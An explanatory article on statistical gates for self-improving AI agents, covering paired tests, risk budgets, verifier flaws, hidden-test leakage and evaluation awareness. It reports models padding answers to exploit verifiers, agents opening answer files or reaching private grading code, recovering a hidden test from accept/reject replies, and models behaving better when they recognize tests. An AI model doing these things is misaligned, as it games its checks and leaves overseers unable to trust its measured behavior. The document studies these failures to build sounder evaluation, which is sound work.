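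Matching seeds helps less when a language model makes the choices. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran a model on the same questions with the same settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Coding agents vary far more because they take many steps. A standard deviation of 1.5 points in score between runs on 500 problems implies that two runs of the same agent get different results on about 22% of them.

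### Counting only the results that changed

Once both versions have attempted the same tasks, the tester can compare them task by task. Suppose 1,000 tasks produce these results:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 450 | 60 |
| Incumbent fails | 40 | 450 |

The incumbent passed 51% of the tasks and the candidate 49%. On 900 tasks they had the same result, which is no evidence that either is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 100 tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of tasks that only the incumbent passes and c the number that only the candidate passes. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this bad for the candidate if the versions are equally good:

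p = P(Binomial(b + c, ½) ≥ b).

The probability p of getting 60 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.03. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so a gate using that limit would reject the candidate. Kübler and colleagues call this test the exact one-sided McNemar test.

A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as independent would reach a different conclusion. The standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000), or 2.2 points, instead of the paired standard error of √100 / 1,000, or 1 point. The 2-point drop would then look unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.19.

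Kübler and colleagues used the test on compressed language models, which are cheaper to run but may be less accurate. One compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.3 points below the original on 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. They conclude that the test can detect drops this small, but they calculated three p-values for each of 13 compressed versions, so one value of 0.025 could easily be luck. The evidence is much stronger for drops of 0.6 and 0.8 points in two other versions, where the p-values were below 0.00002. The test flagged no regression in four reruns of an unchanged model, three of them on different software or hardware setups.

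They also suggest saving time by removing questions whose results rarely change. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions with some added randomness and found that nearly half never switched between right and wrong. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of those on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. This shortcut is risky for a self-improving agent because a rewrite may destroy an ability that the incumbent always had, and the loss would show up on the questions the tester had removed.

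The test needs a pass-or-fail result for every task, so someone must be able to tell whether the agent passed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes counting violations of a metamorphic relation or a stated property instead when there is no oracle. If the candidate alone violates the mirror relation on 60 pairs of Breakout states, and the incumbent alone violates it on 40 other pairs, the p-value is again 0.03. The candidate is probably less consistent than the incumbent, but it may not play any worse.

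For the van planner, the tester can count how many address lists get a longer route than before and how many get a shorter one. This count ignores the size of the differences, so 60 routes that grew by 1 kilometer each would outweigh 40 that shrank by 10 kilometers each.

### How many runs are enough?

A test may find no significant drop only because it used too few tasks. If a candidate is truly 2 percentage points worse and results change on 10% of tasks, the paired test with 1,000 tasks will miss the regression more than a third of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, the tester needs about 6.2f/d² tasks, where f is the share of tasks whose results change and d is the true drop, which gives 1,550 tasks here. If results change on 22% of tasks, as they do between runs of a typical coding agent, the tester needs about 3,400.

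Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, built a tool that returns one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs, and it succeeds in 45 of 50. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches down to 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same success rate, the lower end of the interval rises to 83% with 100 runs, which is still inconclusive, and to just above 85% with 200 runs, which is a pass.

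When the verdict is inconclusive, the gate can trigger more runs or refer the case to a person, as Bhardwaj recommends. If neither is possible, keeping the incumbent is usually safer, because a missed regression does more lasting harm than a false alarm.

Bhardwaj estimates that a regression check takes about 100 runs per scenario. This assumes a drop of 10 percentage points, a 5% false-alarm rate, a 90% chance of catching the drop and an agent that nearly always succeeds. For comparing two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, the same report gives the formula

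n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 214 runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 420, and from 90% to 85% about 745.

A sequential test can reduce these numbers by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald's version compares two possibilities, for example that the candidate succeeds 90% of the time, like the incumbent, or only 80%:

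1. The tester starts with a ratio of 1.
2. After each failure, the tester multiplies the ratio by 2, because failures are twice as likely at a success rate of 80% (0.2 / 0.1).
3. After each success, the tester multiplies it by 0.89 (0.8 / 0.9).
4. If the ratio reaches 18, the tester declares a regression. If it falls to 0.105, the candidate passes.

Five failures in a row are enough to reject the candidate, and twenty successes in a row to pass it. On average the test takes a little over 50 runs, about half as many as a fixed-size test. It assumes the tester already knows the incumbent's success rate.

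In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents succeeded in every run, and the experiments included no planted regressions. The results show how quickly the test clears an agent that never fails, but not how often it catches one that has become worse. The report also describes a "fingerprint" of each run, made of 14 numbers describing features such as the tools used and the length of the output. The fingerprint's reported detection rate of 86% is for changes in behavior, including harmless ones.

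### Twenty decisions in a row

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single decision. If you test twenty harmless rewrites independently at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Each false alarm wastes one round if the gate rejects only candidates that test significantly worse. A gate that accepts only candidates that test significantly better has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of twenty candidates that are no better than the incumbent, and that one may be worse.

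Many self-improving agents use no statistical test and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A second model proposed changes to their instructions, and each change was scored on 40 math problems. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points.

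ZayxShawn replaced this rule with a test that works like a series of bets on the candidate. The stake starts at 1. It grows by half each time only the candidate solves a problem, and halves each time only the incumbent does. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the tester checks after every problem. An ordinary p-value checked repeatedly lacks this protection, because each check is another chance for it to fall below the threshold by luck.

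With this test, the loop accepted less than one change per run when there was little to gain. In other runs, the experimenter planted a harmful instruction, and the test accepted only its removal. The simple rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those were useless or harmful. These results come from three to five runs per condition and cover only changes to instructions.

The bets are too large to detect modest gains reliably. If a candidate wins 60 of 100 changed results, a stake of 1 shrinks to 1.5^60 × 0.5^40, or about 0.03. Over many changed results, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of them. Smaller bets would detect small gains more reliably but take longer to confirm large ones. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one error rises with the number of candidates.

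### A risk budget for the whole run

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy results. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the risk of error over the entire run. They have revised the paper substantially since first posting it in October 2025.

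A false acceptance here means accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. To keep the chance of even one below 5%, the k-th test may use a risk of

0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The kth test gets an error risk of 5%/[k(k + 1)], so the first gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and so on. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the risks never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts. The tests needn't be independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual risks.

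The price is that later candidates need stronger evidence. Using the paired test with 100 changed results, a candidate needs this many wins:

| Test | Risk allowed | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any single test at 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1st in the run | 2.5% | 61 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 63 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 67 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 69 |

If the tester knows in advance that there will be exactly twenty tests, each can get 0.25% instead, which requires 65 wins every time.

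The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The measure of success must stay the same during the run. The tester must finalize the candidate before drawing its test cases, and must count failed and interrupted tests against the budget. The agent must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of risk used so far. An agent that is still discovering what counts as success breaks the first assumption whenever it changes its measure, and the guarantee does not apply to the new measure.

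Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates areas under curves and has to choose how finely to divide them. They knew the correct answers, so they could count errors exactly. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, and every gate began with a quick check on eight tasks:

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Tasks solved at the end | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
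| Quick check only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Quick check, then a test at 5% risk | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Quick check, then a test from the risk budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The second test prevented the errors, but sharing out the risk only added evaluations here. When the answers had to be more precise, even the quick check made no errors, and the risk budget tripled the number of evaluations for no benefit.

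In a second simulation, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that were harmless because they had no effect. It also blocked useful changes. When the available gains were small, the gate accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests at the 5% level.

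They also used the gate in training an image classifier. On 25,000 randomly drawn test images, the first candidate alone was right on 3,941 and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the test it alone was right on 401 images and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. These two decisions show that the procedure can work in practice but give little evidence about its error rate over a long run. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier learning experiments as exploratory because the records do not show that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

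Sengupta builds on this budget for agents that edit their own instructions and step limits. An accepted edit can change the situations the agent later encounters, and Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds in that case. The gate was also too slow for the live coding experiments, which ran without it.

### Small losses that add up

A gate that accepts only proven improvements rarely lets performance slip. Many gates are more lenient and either reject only proven regressions or allow a small loss, as the sealed gate of Guo and colleagues does. A 5% loss allowed in each round can compound to a 40% loss in ten rounds. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this gradual decline in medical prediction software, where it is called "bio-creep".

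Losses can also build up without any official tolerance, because small regressions are hard to detect. Suppose an agent proposes ten candidates, each 1 point worse than the incumbent it would replace, and results change on 10% of 1,000 tasks each time. The paired test has about a three in four chance of missing each regression, so the gate will accept seven or eight of them. Comparing the latest version with the original would easily reveal the total loss of 7 or 8 points, which is about five times the standard error even if results differ on 20% of the tasks between those two versions.

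The tester should keep a fixed early version and compare every candidate with it as well as with the incumbent. If the gate allows a total loss of 5% against the fixed version, that limit stays the same no matter how many rounds follow. The early version must stay runnable, because an old score may come from different tasks or from a language model that its provider has since updated.

A fixed reference becomes too lenient as the agent improves. If the score has risen from 100 to 200, a rule that allows a 5% loss against the original would accept a fall to 95. The tester can prevent this by adding a newer reference whenever a large test confirms a gain, and keeping the original. Each extra comparison can also be wrong by chance, so it needs its own share of the risk budget.

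## Do checks keep working when agents are selected by them?

A gate can use a statistical test to check whether a higher score was luck, but the test can't establish whether the score still measures quality. A check that works well on ordinary candidates may fail on candidates that an agent has developed to pass it.

Consider a check that accepts every good candidate and rejects 98% of the bad ones. Suppose the few bad candidates that get through share a flaw that the check cannot detect and that is easy to reproduce. An agent that builds on accepted work will then produce more and more candidates with this flaw:

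| Out of 1,000 candidates | Ordinary candidates | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Bad and accepted | 18 | 500 |
| Bad and rejected | 882 | 400 |
| Miss rate | 2% | 56% |

The same check's miss rate has risen from 2% to 56% because the candidates have changed. A miss rate measured on ordinary candidates does little to predict how often the check will miss after many rounds of selection.

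*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robots' behavior and finds that researchers validate them in three ways. They compare a check's verdicts with human labels, train a robot with the check and measure its performance, or look for behavior that scores well but is wrong. Comparing verdicts with labels on a fixed set of recordings measures only the miss rate in the table's first column. The survey also finds that checks become less credible as they become faster, run more often and use fewer resources, which is a problem for an agent that needs a verdict every few minutes.

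### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this process in language models that learn from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects their answers. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q).

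Training increases p, but q can increase too. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 40%. Write p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change. Correctness falls whenever

p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′.

The left side is what the model loses as accepted answers shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is what it gains from higher acceptance.

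Two things can raise q. First, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces such answers in proportion to how common they already are. Second, a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. In a simple simulation, acceptance and correctness both rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

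You cannot tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. If it gives the same verdicts when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong, training produces the same record in both cases. Any alarm based on that record is then equally likely to go off in either case, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 100%. This is the worst case of the limit on gates that Guo and colleagues derived. A person who knows the task can do better by reading the answers, but that adds information the verifier did not have.

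Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

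The researchers then audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust training, making the errors they had found less likely while changing the growth of acceptance as little as possible. If total acceptance stays fixed, any drop in accepted errors is matched by an equal rise in accepted correct answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The conditions were favorable, since there was one obvious shortcut and the audits were always right. The researchers had also first trained the model on a mix of examples that included both correct answers and accepted errors, so it did not have to discover either.

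### Which verifier errors do models exploit?

To compare different kinds of error, experimenters need to know the true score of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate this score. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the requested tool and the agent's level of authorization. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision. The true score rewards a model for citing those features and penalizes it for citing others.

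The researchers made seven kinds of flawed verifier, trained copies of a model with 4 billion parameters against them, and recorded the true score throughout. Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model's true score was 0.73 at the start. The table leaves out one verifier, an AI judge, and gives two scores where the researchers ran the training twice:

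| What the verifier does | Selection error | True score after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores explanations exactly | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 | Normal learning |
| Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 | Exploited |
| Rewards citing the right features and ignores extra ones | 13% | 0.69 | Exploited |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 | Learning nearly stopped |
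| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 | Little harm |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 | Learning diluted |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.64 | Learning diluted |
| Confuses similar features | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 | Little harm |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 | No clear harm |

The model learned to exploit the two verifiers that did not penalize extra features by padding its explanations, citing eight features where three had determined the outcome. On unfamiliar rules, the verifier that rewarded any sufficient set of features gave a score of 0.94 when the true score was 0.67.

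The verifier that checked only the decision caused a different problem. This type of training compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The model nearly always got the decision right, so its answers to a given question all received the same reward, and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Random misreadings at the higher rates left the model scoring below where it started, and about as low as the models that had learned to pad. But the noisy verifiers' own scores were also low, so somebody watching the training would have seen that it was going badly, whereas the reported score looks nearly perfect when a verifier is being exploited.

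In the original experiments, the loss of true score compared with exact training roughly followed the formula

loss ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that changed the model. The factor β was 1.81 for verifiers that usually scored explanations too high and 0.77 for those that usually scored them too low. Overly generous verifiers therefore did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of wrong ranking.

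The exact numbers changed when the researchers repeated the work with other software and models. The verifier that rewarded any sufficient set caused a loss of 0.22 points in the original experiments, but only 0.02 to 0.10 points in ten repetitions. All ten showed a loss, though three of the losses could have been due to chance. Generous verifiers again caused larger losses, but the ratio could have been anywhere from 1 to 10.

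The AI judge did no measurable harm. It picked the worse explanation 9% of the time and tended to score slightly too low, and the model trained with it reached 0.87, though this was a single run. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a verifier's selection error before using it, on examples that include padded and partly wrong explanations. This requires knowing the true ranking of those examples.

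All these experiments, like the earlier one with renamed trains, changed a model's weights. A gate for code rewrites is applied to far fewer candidates, so exploitation may take longer to develop. Selection error still matters there because it is the rate at which a gate keeps the worse of two versions.

### How yes-or-no answers use up a hidden test

A tester can make a check harder to exploit by hiding it, as in the sealed audit that told agents only "accept" or "reject". But each reply reveals something. Suppose a hidden test has four yes-or-no questions with the correct answers yes, no, no, yes. The agent can read the questions but has no idea of the answers. It starts with "yes" to everything and changes one answer per round, and the gate accepts a change only if the score rises:

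| Round | Change | Hidden score | Reply | Answers the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 of 4 | | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| 1 | First answer to "no" | 1 of 4 | Reject | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | Second answer to "no" | 3 of 4 | Accept | yes, no, yes, yes |
| 3 | Third answer to "no" | 4 of 4 | Accept | yes, no, no, yes |
| 4 | Fourth answer to "no" | 3 of 4 | Reject | yes, no, no, yes |

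After four one-word replies, the agent has a perfect score and has learned nothing that would help with new questions. The same method would work on 100 questions in 100 rounds.

An agent that cannot see the questions and isn't trying to cheat can still overfit. If twenty candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, the best of them will score about 59% on average on a hidden test of 100 tasks. A gate that keeps the highest scorer will record a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. Using fresh tasks for each decision would prevent this, but they are often expensive.

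Organizers of machine-learning competitions face the same problem, because participants submit many entries and see a score for each on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It works as follows, with error rates as scores, so that lower is better:

1. The organizer chooses a step size η and keeps the hidden data secret.
2. A participant submits an entry, and the organizer measures its error on the hidden data.
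3. If the error is more than η below the published best, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old best score and reveals nothing else.

With η at 2 percentage points, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Error on hidden data | Published best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 32% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 32% |
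| 3 | 28.1% | 28% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 28% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 26% |

The participant cannot tell that the fourth entry scored better than the third, so changing one answer at a time and checking the score no longer works. In a test of 100 questions, one answer changes the error by one percentage point, so the published score stays the same whether the change was right or wrong.

The method works because the published score can improve only a limited number of times. With η at 5 points, there can be at most about 20 improvements between 100% error and zero, however many entries the participant submits. This leaves relatively few possible histories of replies, and the participant's next entry can depend only on that history. Blum and Hardt count the histories and prove that, with n hidden examples and t submissions,

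P(published best is off by more than ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

The leaderboard's error is the difference between the score it reports and the true error of the best entry so far. With the best choice of η, this error shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/3) and grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of that number.

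The guarantee requires a lot of data. The organizer needs about 40,000 hidden examples to be 95% sure that the published best score is within 10 points of the true best after 100 submissions, with ε and η both at 5 points. For 1,000 submissions, about 50,000 are enough. About 400 would be enough if the participant had to finalize all 100 entries before seeing any score. These figures assume the worst possible participant, and an ordinary one distorts the leaderboard much less. Blum and Hardt reanalyzed a real competition that had little overfitting, and their method produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Under a deliberate attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while theirs developed only a small bias.

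*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the method, which makes the error shrink as 1/n^0.4. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with 8 times before. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a participant has several accounts, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to an agent that develops ten separate lines of rewrites against one hidden test.

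The sealed gate of Guo and colleagues lacks this guarantee. It accepts candidates that score slightly below the incumbent, so it can keep accepting them indefinitely, and the number of possible histories can double every round. A gate that required a clear improvement each time would reveal less, but it would also reject harmless rewrites that only simplify the code.

None of this helps if the agent can read the hidden test. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave 12 models text games with planted flaws, which the models exploited in 17.2% of runs on average. When the models could access a file containing the answer, they opened it in 12.7% of runs. Explicitly forbidding such behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached private grading code on the company's own computers, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz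 quotes in *AI #195* (2026). Testers therefore have to check whether an audit is secret from the agent.

### Letting the judge improve too

A fixed judge can eventually stop being useful. In one experiment by Iacob and colleagues, an AI writer improved its papers under a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used for the evaluation, although human reviewers had accepted only half of the papers in the underlying dataset. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine (June 2026), therefore lets the judges improve alongside the agents.

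The search runs in periods called epochs. One frozen judge grades all the work in an epoch, while an AI model edits the code of the agents and of rival judges. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the old judge only if it scores higher on the anchor of known answers. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old judge but keeps other results, such as whether a program passed its tests.

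The system compares cautious estimates of the anchor scores, so a rival judge cannot win with a few lucky answers. A judge that is right on 5 of 5 examples gets an estimate of about 61%, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 73%.

Erasing scores could require the system to regrade a lot of old work. The epochs therefore double in length, which keeps the total number of repeated gradings below twice the number of evaluations in the whole search. When the researchers kept the old scores, outdated evidence piled up, the system stopped replacing judges, and the search kept returning to the same agents.

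The selection rule also has a guarantee. Let Q be a judge's exact score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate b is within η of it (here η is a measurement error, not a step size). If the new judge has the highest estimate, then for any other judge, including the old one,

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(other) − η ≥ Q(other) − 2η.

With estimates accurate to 3 points, a replacement can lower the anchor score by at most 6 points. Losses from several unlucky replacements could add up, unless the system tests every judge on the whole anchor, which makes the estimation error η zero. The guarantee also covers only the examples in the anchor. Choosing one judge after another on the same examples can overfit the judges to those examples, just as repeated submissions can overfit models to a leaderboard.

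The coding results favor the new system, but by small margins. Its best agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 21 (75.0%) for a similar search without an evolving judge. On Polyglot, another benchmark, the new system passed 119 of 166 tasks and the other search passed 116.

It is also doubtful that better judging produced the gain on DeepSWE. The system replaced the code reviewer three times before it found the winning agent, but the reviewers of that period still accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Only the last reviewer, which took over later, could tell good patches from bad. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, the results were:

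| | Earlier reviewers | Last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches that failed the tests (misses) | 85% | 19% |
| Rejected patches that passed the tests (false alarms) | 11% | 53% |
| Sum | 96% | 72% |

The winning agent may also have benefited because work on the coder could improve the reviewer, and vice versa. Of the accepted code changes, 83% either affected parts that the two shared or changed both of them.

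Papers are a harder case because the system can check a reviewer against past decisions, but there are no known correct scores for the papers an AI writer produces. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the winning writer's papers, compared with 21.8% of those from the ordinary search. One of the reviewers came from the same search as the winning writer, but without that reviewer the rates were still 44% and 26%. Individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers, so the choice of reviewer affected the acceptance rate more than the improvement in writing did.

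Results on mathematical proofs show more clearly how selection can favor one grader's preferences. Iacob and colleagues had three AI graders mark solutions to 20 Olympiad problems. The grader that had evolved alongside their best proof writer gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of a hand-built writer's proofs. Averaged across the three graders, the evolved writer scored 4.33 out of 7 and the hand-built one 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the writer, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

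The researchers also tried to correct the paper reviewers' bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the ordinary search accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. After each replacement in the new system, the researchers collected the AI papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the biased one. This method treats all of the old reviewer's acceptances of AI papers as mistakes, but no human expert read those papers, so nobody knows how many deserved to be accepted.

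### Can models judge research?

The reference standard for a judge of research has to come from people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced researchers' opinions of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time when they were strongly confident. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and the estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

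The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. Used as a gate, it would pick the wrong proposal 40% of the time, compared with 9% for the AI judge that did no harm in the experiments on allow-or-block decisions. The 60% may be partly luck, because random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of ten guessing models would score about 58% on average. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

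An agent can do well at other tasks and still judge research poorly. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents. The team thinks future models could close the gap with human researchers.

A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also uses only pairs on which researchers agreed, so it leaves out the closer cases that would often reach a gate for research. And agreement among researchers does not prove that the preferred proposal would have produced better results.

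Another benchmark shows how a judge can look reliable by approving everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify unsound research proposals. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share caught to 55.6%, but the model then rejected a quarter of the sound proposals. The sum of the two error rates, for approving unsound proposals and rejecting sound ones, fell from 95% to 70%.

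Models do much better at research when they can measure success. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had developed methods to reduce ten known behavioral failures in AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. So selecting methods by their scores produced improvements that other checks confirmed. But somebody had already defined the failures and found ways to measure them.

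### Models that recognize tests

A hidden test measures behavior in real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Some models now reason about whether they are being tested and how they will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks this as "verbalized metagaming", meaning that the model mentions grading or rewards in its written reasoning. A few days after publishing it, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the evidence that the model recognizes evaluations. Counting mentions of grading or rewards may underestimate the problem, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

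The newer Claude models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested raise the same difficulty, because they attacked less often than Mythos 5 but mentioned possible tests more often.

Selection can make this worse. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it believes it is being tested. In real use, it always believes the situation is real. The results then depend on how many tests it recognizes:

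| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognized | 90% | 99% |
| Misbehavior in tests | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Misbehavior in real use | 20% | 20% |

The candidate looks more than twice as safe, but its behavior in real use is the same. A gate that keeps the version with the fewest observed failures will accept it. Repeating this selection can produce agents that are better at recognizing tests. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong result more precise. To detect this, the tester needs tests that the agent cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.
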